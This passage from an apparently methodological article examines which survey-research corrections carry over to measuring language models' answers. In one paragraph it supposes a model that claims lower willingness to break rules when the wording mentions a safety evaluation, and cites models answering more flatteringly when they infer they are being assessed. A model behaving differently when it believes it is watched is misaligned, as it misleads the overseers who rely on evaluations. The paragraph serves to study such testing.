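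People had labelled the same tweets under five designs. The fairest comparison leaves out the model designs that asked for confidence, since nobody asked the people for it. For offensive language, the standard deviation across designs was 4.6 points for the models and 3.3 for people. For hate speech, it was 5.1 and 2.7. The models were therefore 1.4 to 1.9 times as sensitive to the design, though the two sets of designs weren't identical and five or six designs give only a rough estimate. Asking for both labels together made people call fewer tweets offensive but made the models call more of them offensive.

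*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) analyzes survey answers from 2,057 Americans who answered the same items twice, typically about four weeks apart. It subtracts the average answer to each item, which removes the differences between questions that everyone shares. Of the remaining variance, 38.8% was noise, 6.4% came from a general tendency to give higher or lower answers, and 54.8% came from people's lasting reactions to particular items.

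That 54.8% is an interaction, like the question-by-wording part, but here it is what the researcher wants to measure. Someone who is conservative on most issues but strongly supports one welfare programme has a real opinion about that programme. However, people saw each item in the same wording both times, so a lasting reaction to a particular phrase would count as part of the opinion. The stable 61.2% is therefore comparable to the result of rerunning one wording. To get a human counterpart to the 0.60 in the worked example, the same people would have to answer several wordings and repeat each one.

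In *Answering the persona, not the person*, the facts in a persona explained 70% of the variance in answers simulated by Gemini and 73% in those simulated by GPT-5-mini, but only 19% in the answers of matched people. Ahn and colleagues' results suggest that much of what the facts leave unexplained in people is stable opinion. The models they tested recovered only about a tenth of people's lasting reactions to particular items, but about a quarter on ten questions about policy support.

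### Keeping the question the same

The calculation counts any difference between wordings as error, so it works only if the wordings have the same meaning. In grading, for example, Kishore treats a prompt that adds a criterion as a new test rather than a rewording. The opposite mistake is to use paraphrases so similar that they hide the effect of wording. Kishore recommends using six to ten wordings and having two experts confirm, before data collection, that the wordings are equivalent.

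Paraphrasing a survey question can make models harder to tell apart. Nguyen and Ahmad at first asked about "the role of God" because one model kept refusing the original question, "How important is God". The typical ratio of noise to differences between models was 1.45 with the paraphrase, the highest of the ten questions, and 0.95 with the original wording.

Translations are harder to judge. *Clash of Languages* (2026) attributes about 62% of the systematic variation in models' political neutrality to the language of the prompt, including its interactions with the model and the topic. Some of this may be error, but a question about the police can also mean different things in Polish and Portuguese, because readers think of different police forces.

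Researchers also disagree about what counts as a rewording. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats an instruction to reason step by step as one of several prompts a researcher might have used. Messing recommends analysing it separately, since reasoning may change what the test measures. Either choice can be reasonable, but the shares of variation they attribute to wording aren't comparable.

The design needs repeats as well as several wordings. Without repeats, the question-by-wording variance can't be separated from the variance between repetitions. Even with repeats, leaving the interactions out of the analysis adds their variance to the leftover variance. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) warns against describing this leftover variance as pure repeat noise. Estimates are also very uncertain when there are only a few wordings or models.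 In Kishore's example, the estimated variance between the three models' average grades was 0.08, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 4.14.

Finally, the method treats an error shared by all the wordings and models as a real difference, just as the classical model treats a steady bias. Kishore built such an error into the simulated grades by making every model favour longer answers. The models' grades rose by 0.23 points on a scale from 0 to 5, relative to the human grades, for about every 9.5 additional words.

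## Which survey corrections work on models

Survey researchers can't stop people from answering inconsistently, so they have developed methods to reduce the errors or allow for them afterwards. The arithmetic works on any set of numbers, but the result is meaningful only if the errors have the cause that the method assumes. That cause is plausible for people but not always for models.

### Averaging several answers

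If the errors in several answers are unrelated, they partly cancel out in the average. The Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, predicts how much this helps. Averaging k answers leaves the variance of the true scores alone and divides the error variance by k. If one answer has a reliability of ρ, the reliability of the average is:

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

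A typical attitude question in Alwin's panels had a reliability of about 0.67. Averaging two such questions raises this to 0.80, four to 0.89 and eight to 0.94.

The formula assumes that the items measure the same thing and that their errors are unrelated. A model's answers often share an error, such as a tendency to agree, and averaging can't remove it. Adding respondents has the same limit, so even ten thousand simulated employees can give a very precise but wrong answer. *Probable but Not Valid* points out that a model's error in simulating people is a bias, so it doesn't shrink as the synthetic sample grows, and that standard errors calculated from that sample leave it out.

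Averaging across wordings can also hide a difference that a researcher is looking for. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model is honest about its willingness to break a rule. The model rates its willingness at 1 out of 5 under ten wordings that mention a safety evaluation, and at 4 under ten that don't. The average is 2.5, an answer the model never gave, and repeating the test would produce 2.5 again. *Probable but Not Valid* cites research that found a similar effect, in which models gave more socially desirable answers to personality items when they could infer that someone was assessing them. Averaging makes sense for estimating a model's typical answer, but an honesty test has to compare the answers under the two kinds of wording.

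### Correcting a correlation for noise

Random error makes two measures look less related than they are. Spearman's correction for attenuation, from 1904, estimates what the correlation would be without it:

corrected r = r / √(r_xx × r_yy)

Here r is the observed correlation, and r_xx and r_yy are the reliabilities of the two measures.

Park and colleagues applied the correction for attenuation to their simulated Americans. On General Social Survey questions with ordered answers, simulations given both a person's interview and survey answers correlated at 0.64 with that person's answers. People's own retest correlation was 0.76, and the simulations' correlation between runs was 0.98. The corrected correlation is 0.64 / √(0.76 × 0.98), or 0.74.

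Almost all of the increase comes from correcting for noise in people's answers. That correction alone gives 0.73, which is usually the better figure to report, because erratic human answers aren't a flaw in the simulation, but the simulation's own noise affects everyone who uses it. The choice hardly matters for a model this repeatable. If the correlation between runs had been 0.60, however, correcting for both sources of noise would have raised the same 0.64 to 0.95, making the simulation seem nearly perfect when the one people actually use is not.

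A simulation could correlate with people's answers more strongly than their own retest answers do. A retest compares two noisy sets of answers, while a simulation that predicted everyone's true score exactly would add no noise of its own. With a retest correlation of 0.76, such a simulation would correlate with people's answers at √0.76, or about 0.87.

Percent agreement has the same problem, and Park and colleagues note that it has no equivalent correction. Dividing the simulations' 72.8% accuracy by people's 79.5% agreement with their own earlier answers gives 92%, but this ratio can exceed 100%. For example, someone who gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question 89% of the time will give the same answer twice only 80% of the time. A simulation that always gave the usual answer would match them 89% of the time and score 111%.

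The correction depends on accurate reliability estimates. If some participants remembered their first answers, as Park and colleagues suspect, the reliability estimate of 0.76 is too high. With a true reliability of 0.70, the corrected correlation would be 0.77. The formula also increases the margin of error along with the correlation. For the economic games, it raised the interview-based simulations' correlation with people from 0.11 to 0.19, which is still very low. For personality traits, it raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.61, so most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation comes from the simulations' errors rather than from people's inconsistent answers.

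Rerunning a model with the same prompt doesn't measure errors due to wording. At temperature 0, the reliability is about 1, so the correction changes nothing, even if the model's answers change with every paraphrase.

### Varying the order of the options

Survey researchers often give different people the answer options in different orders, so that no option gains an overall advantage from its position. They assume that once the order effects cancel out, the results reflect people's opinions.

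Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, found that many models showed very little preference among answers once the effect of option order was averaged out. In their census experiment, described earlier, they gave 25 questions to models ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and Llama 3, and averaged each model's probabilities over every possible order of the options or a large sample of orders. The base models' averages were almost evenly split across the options, regardless of the question or the model's size. They were about as evenly split on whether a person had given birth in the past year, to which most Americans answer no, as on whether the person was male or female.

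If a model picks the option labelled "A" 70% of the time, whatever it stands for, then each answer to a two-option question gets 70% in one order and 30% in the other. Averaging the two orders gives each answer 50%. This removes the bias toward "A", but it can't create an opinion the model didn't have.

Instruction-tuned models' answers varied more from question to question, but they were still closer to an even split than to the census. Even GPT-4, the closest match to the census, was nearer to it than to an even split on only six of the 25 questions.

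Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a related pattern on opinion surveys, where models appeared to agree most with whichever social groups were most evenly split. The problem is therefore not limited to questions such as those about giving birth, which arguably have no sensible answer for a model with no persona. The finding also undermines claims that a model represents a particular group, such as people on low incomes.

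The most capable recent models depend much less on the order of the options, at least when questions have right answers. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) shuffled the options on an American law school admission test. Shuffling changed 0.5 to 6.2% of answers from leading models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, compared with 25 to 30% for small models.

Position bias can also be small on questions of judgement. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) gave models crisis scenarios with five options in random order. In 29,580 answers about escalation, Claude chose the first option 22.1% of the time and each of the others about 19 to 20% of the time. *CCD-Bench* (2025) describes the position bias of 17 models on cultural dilemmas as negligible, which slightly understates it. When the models chose the answer representing Confucian Asia, it was in the first of ten positions 15.6%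 of the time, compared with 10% for an even spread.

Evenly spread choices don't prove that a model ignores the order, because a model answering at random would spread its choices evenly too. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) splits the unevenness into two factors: the share of questions on which the answer changes with the order, and how strongly those changing answers favour particular positions. The small models on the law school test often changed their answers with the order, but the changing answers only weakly favoured particular positions. Researchers should therefore report how often the answer to the same question changes. They can check this for every question they put to a model, whereas a person who saw one question in five orders would soon notice the repetition.

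The checks don't require many versions of each question. Five options have 120 possible orders, but five rotations are enough to put each option in every position once. A scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" makes sense only forwards or backwards, so it needs just two versions. According to *GYROval* (2026), telling a model that the options are in random order, or having it reason first, doesn't get rid of the bias. Reordering is then the only workable remedy if a provider reveals the model's text but not its probabilities. *QSTN* (2025), a software toolkit for giving questionnaires to models, automates the reordering.

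### Reverse-worded items

As described earlier, a tendency to agree cancels out of the total if half the items on an anxiety scale describe a calm person. Meyer and colleagues use the same balance to estimate the trait and the tendency separately. On a scale with midpoint m, let F be a respondent's average answer to the anxious statements and R the average answer to the calm ones, before any reversal of scores:

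trait = m + (F − R)/2

bias = (F + R)/2 − m

Suppose a model averages 4.2 on the anxious statements and 3.8 on the calm ones, on a scale from 1 to 5. A researcher who used only the anxious statements would report an anxiety score of 4.2, while one who used only the calm statements would reverse the 3.8 and report 2.2. Averaging these two scores gives a trait score of 3.2, close to the middle of the scale, and the model's bias is one point towards agreement.

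People who agree more with the anxious statements agree less with the calm ones, and in the study's human sample, average agreement with the two sets correlated at −0.82. Across the 56 models, the correlation was +0.68. The same pattern appeared on a wider set of 29 scales and tasks, where Cronbach's alpha across the models was between 0.85 and 0.96 when nearly all the items were worded in the same direction, but close to zero or negative when half of them were reversed.

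Balanced items therefore detect the bias well, but they don't necessarily produce a usable trait score. However, a low alpha across models may partly mean that the models differ little in anxiety, and it doesn't show that each model's answers are unstable. The bias is also smaller in commercial models, which averaged 0.23 on an index of bias across all the instruments, compared with 0.48 for open models and 0.09 for the average person.

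Balancing can even change the apparent direction of a bias. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models questions about legal texts in several forms, such as whether they agreed that a sentence was a definition and whether they disagreed. Braun concluded that in English the models lean towards "no", whatever "no" means. But for the "disagree" questions, Braun compared the number of "no" answers with how often the model had chosen the second option in a neutral version, even though "no" in those questions corresponds to the first option.

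Treating each "agree" question and its "disagree" counterpart as a balanced pair avoids the mistake. A consistent model would answer "yes" to exactly one question in each pair, or 3,394 times across the 3,394 English pairs. Llama 3.1 8B answered "yes" 4,283 times, three other models did so more than 4,000 times, and GPT-4o did so 3,335 times. So four of the five models leaned towards "yes" on these questions, as people do, unless the extra "yes" answers came from misreading the double negative in "no, I don't disagree".

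Confusion of that kind is the main risk with reversed items. *Probable but Not Valid* tested decision models, a new type that returns a probability for each point on the scale instead of text. One of them gave "I usually resist new ideas" an average rating of 3.86 out of 5 when answering as Lithuanian employees. The employees' own average was 1.86. Meyer's formulas would count such a misreading partly as a bias towards agreement, so researchers should look at the two kinds of item separately as well. (Misread negatives don't explain the results of Meyer and colleagues, which hardly changed when they left out reversed items containing a negation.)

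Reversed items also can't remove a bias towards flattering answers. A respondent who wants to look calm will reject the anxious statements and accept the calm ones, as a calm person would. The usual remedy is to word the question so that the less admirable answer sounds acceptable. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) tried this with GPT-4.1-mini on ten survey questions about values, simulating people in the Netherlands, Germany and Great Britain. Results improved in all three countries on two questions, one about the environment and the economy and one about having a strong leader.

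### Offering "don't know"

With a "don't know" option, fewer people without an opinion invent an answer, but people who have an opinion can also choose it to avoid thinking. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) leaves a neutral option out of its survey for this reason, citing research by Krosnick and colleagues.

Developers often train models to avoid taking sides, so a model may give a neutral answer even though it has no effort to save. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when asked which of two things they preferred. Depending on the model, 48.2 to 100% of the answers were neutral. Forcing a choice would have produced many preferences that the models may not have.

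However, a neutral answer may mean either that the model has no preference or that its training discourages it from stating one. To find out which, researchers can remove the neutral option and repeat the question with the alternatives in both orders. If the model keeps choosing the same alternative, it had a leaning, but if its choice changes with the order, the neutral answer was accurate.

The wording of the opt-out option also matters. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) argues that a middle category is not the same as an option to decline to answer, because people choose the middle for various reasons. In *SATA-BENCH* (2025), three small models picked answers to a question one at a time until they picked a stopping option. They tended to pick too many answers when that option was "I don't know", and did slightly better when it was "none of the above".

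The position of a "don't know" option in the list can also affect whether a model answers. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports that a model chose "unknown" 92.6% of the time when it came first and about 95% of the time otherwise. The overall difference is small, but on 7.8% of the questions the position alone decided whether the model answered.

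Giving models the option to abstain doesn't make their remaining answers less biased. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) added this option to several tests of social bias, and the results rarely moved by more than five percentage points. How often a model abstained didn't predict how biased it was when it did answer.

### Fatigue, effort and memory

To answer a survey question properly, a person has to understand it, recall what is relevant, weigh it up and fit the result to the options. In 1991 Krosnick argued that many people do just enough of this to give an acceptable answer, which he called satisficing. They take the first reasonable option, agree with the statement, or give the same rating to everything. He expected more satisficing when the question is hard, the respondent finds such thinking difficult, or motivation is low. To reduce it, researchers keep questionnaires short,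 simplify questions, pay people and explain why the survey matters.

Some models' answers look just like satisficing. Five of the 56 models that Meyer and colleagues tested gave the same number for all 300 items. But each item came in a new session, so boredom can't explain the pattern, and shortening the questionnaire to ten items wouldn't have prevented it. Payment wouldn't help either, because a model has no wish to finish early. If answers do get worse late in a long session, the likely cause is the accumulated text, which starting a new session removes.

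The closest thing a model has to effort is the amount of reasoning it writes before answering. Researchers usually control this directly, so they can report and vary it instead of inferring it from careless answers. Models also don't need corrections for memory. Panel researchers wait weeks so that people forget their earlier answers, but a new session clears a model's earlier answers immediately.

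Attention checks are an exception, because they can be useful even though inattention isn't the problem. In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026) had nine models rate how harmful various claims were, answering as men and as women. The researchers expected men and women to give similar ratings to harmless, obvious claims, such as "A circle is round", but different ratings to claims about abortion.

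No model met both expectations. One version of GPT-3.5 produced a gap of 0.72 points on the harmless claims, while GPT-4 had no gap on those claims but hardly any on abortion either. The test is strict because, with many repeated answers, even a trivial gap counts as a failure. GPT-4.1 failed with a gap of 0.12 on the harmless claims, although its gap on abortion was 0.43.

Neumann and colleagues also asked models for the average person's rating, which should lie between the ratings for men and women. Across 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt, only 12 met this condition on at least 80% of the claims. Neither check needs a large human sample, so researchers can run both before they pay for one.

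### Three waves and model versions

Survey researchers need three waves of interviews to separate random error from real change. A fixed model doesn't change between sessions, so two runs are enough to measure its random error.

A series of releases is more like a panel survey, since Claude or GPT may really answer differently after an update. But Heise's three-wave method fits it poorly because it assumes that every wave is equally reliable. Newer models can be much steadier than older ones, as Park and colleagues found when they compared Claude Opus 5.5 with GPT-4o. The method also assumes that the first wave affects the third only through the second, but a developer might build the third version from the first, or from scratch.

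Researchers can instead rerun each version to measure its reliability, then apply the correction for attenuation. Suppose two versions have reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.95, and their answers to the same questions correlate at 0.70. The estimated correlation between their true scores is 0.70 / √(0.80 × 0.95), or about 0.80. This is below 1, so the update did change some answers. The method works only while the old version is still available to rerun.

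An update can change a model's behavior a lot or hardly at all. *Probable but Not Valid* scored how closely simulated employees resembled the real ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. In eight of ten product lines the newest release scored lower than an earlier one, and in five of them the drop was larger than the sampling noise. Claude Opus fell from 0.79 to 0.74 to 0.61 over three releases, although most of the latest drop came from the noisiest part of the score. Two versions of a decision model called Decider gave the same rounded answer 98% of the time. A reliability coefficient from one version therefore can't be assumed to hold for the next.

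### Testing questions before using them

Survey researchers can also try to predict a question's quality. Willem Saris and Irmtraud Gallhofer drew on experiments in which the same people answered questions on several topics in several formats. These experiments separate variation due to people's opinions from variation due to the format and random error. Saris and Gallhofer then recorded features of each question, such as its length and number of answer options, and worked out how they relate to quality. Their program, the Survey Quality Predictor, uses these relationships to estimate the quality of new questions before anyone is asked them.

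The estimates describe how people respond, and there is little reason to expect them to hold for models. For example, a long list of options read aloud strains a listener's memory but not a model's. Other changes may affect models more than people. Lin cites a test of reasoning about other people's beliefs on which GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 0% when an object was *on* a box instead of *in* it. A predictor trained on human answers would presumably rate the two versions about equally.

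The method itself could still work if researchers ran the format experiments on models, which they could do quickly and cheaply, and estimated new relationships. They would probably have to do this separately for each model, because *GYROval* describes option biases as specific to the model rather than shared across its family.

In cognitive pretesting, interviewers ask a few people to think aloud or to put a question into their own words, which reveals misunderstandings. A model can generate an explanation of how it understood a question, but that explanation may not describe how it produced the answer. Its answers are better evidence. For example, an item with a known answer, like the one about resisting new ideas, shows whether a model misses reversed wording.

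Lin also recommends expert review, a pilot test and removing wording that makes sense only for people. For example, a model can't attend parties, so "I like to go to parties" is a poor item unless the model is answering as a person who can.

| Survey remedy | Use with a model | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting for noise in people's answers | Carries over | The human reliability must be accurate |
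| Varying the order of the options | Carries over | Also report how often the answer changes |
| Averaging several items | Carries over with changes | Vary the wording, and keep the separate answers for honesty tests |
| Reverse-worded items | Carries over with changes | Check that the model understands the reversal |
| "Don't know" options | Carries over with changes | Vary their position, then repeat the question without them |
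| Attention checks | Carries over with changes | They test whether answers make sense, not effort |
| Three-wave panels | Carries over with changes | Only for successive versions, with the reliability of each measured by reruns |
| Predicting question quality | Carries over with changes | Estimate the relationships again from models' answers |
| Cognitive pretesting | Carries over with changes | Rely on test items more than on the model's explanations |
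| Shorter questionnaires and payments | Does not carry over | A model doesn't get tired or bored |
| Waiting between interviews | Does not carry over | A new session already removes the earlier answer |
| Adding more simulated respondents | Does not carry over | The model's bias stays the same size |
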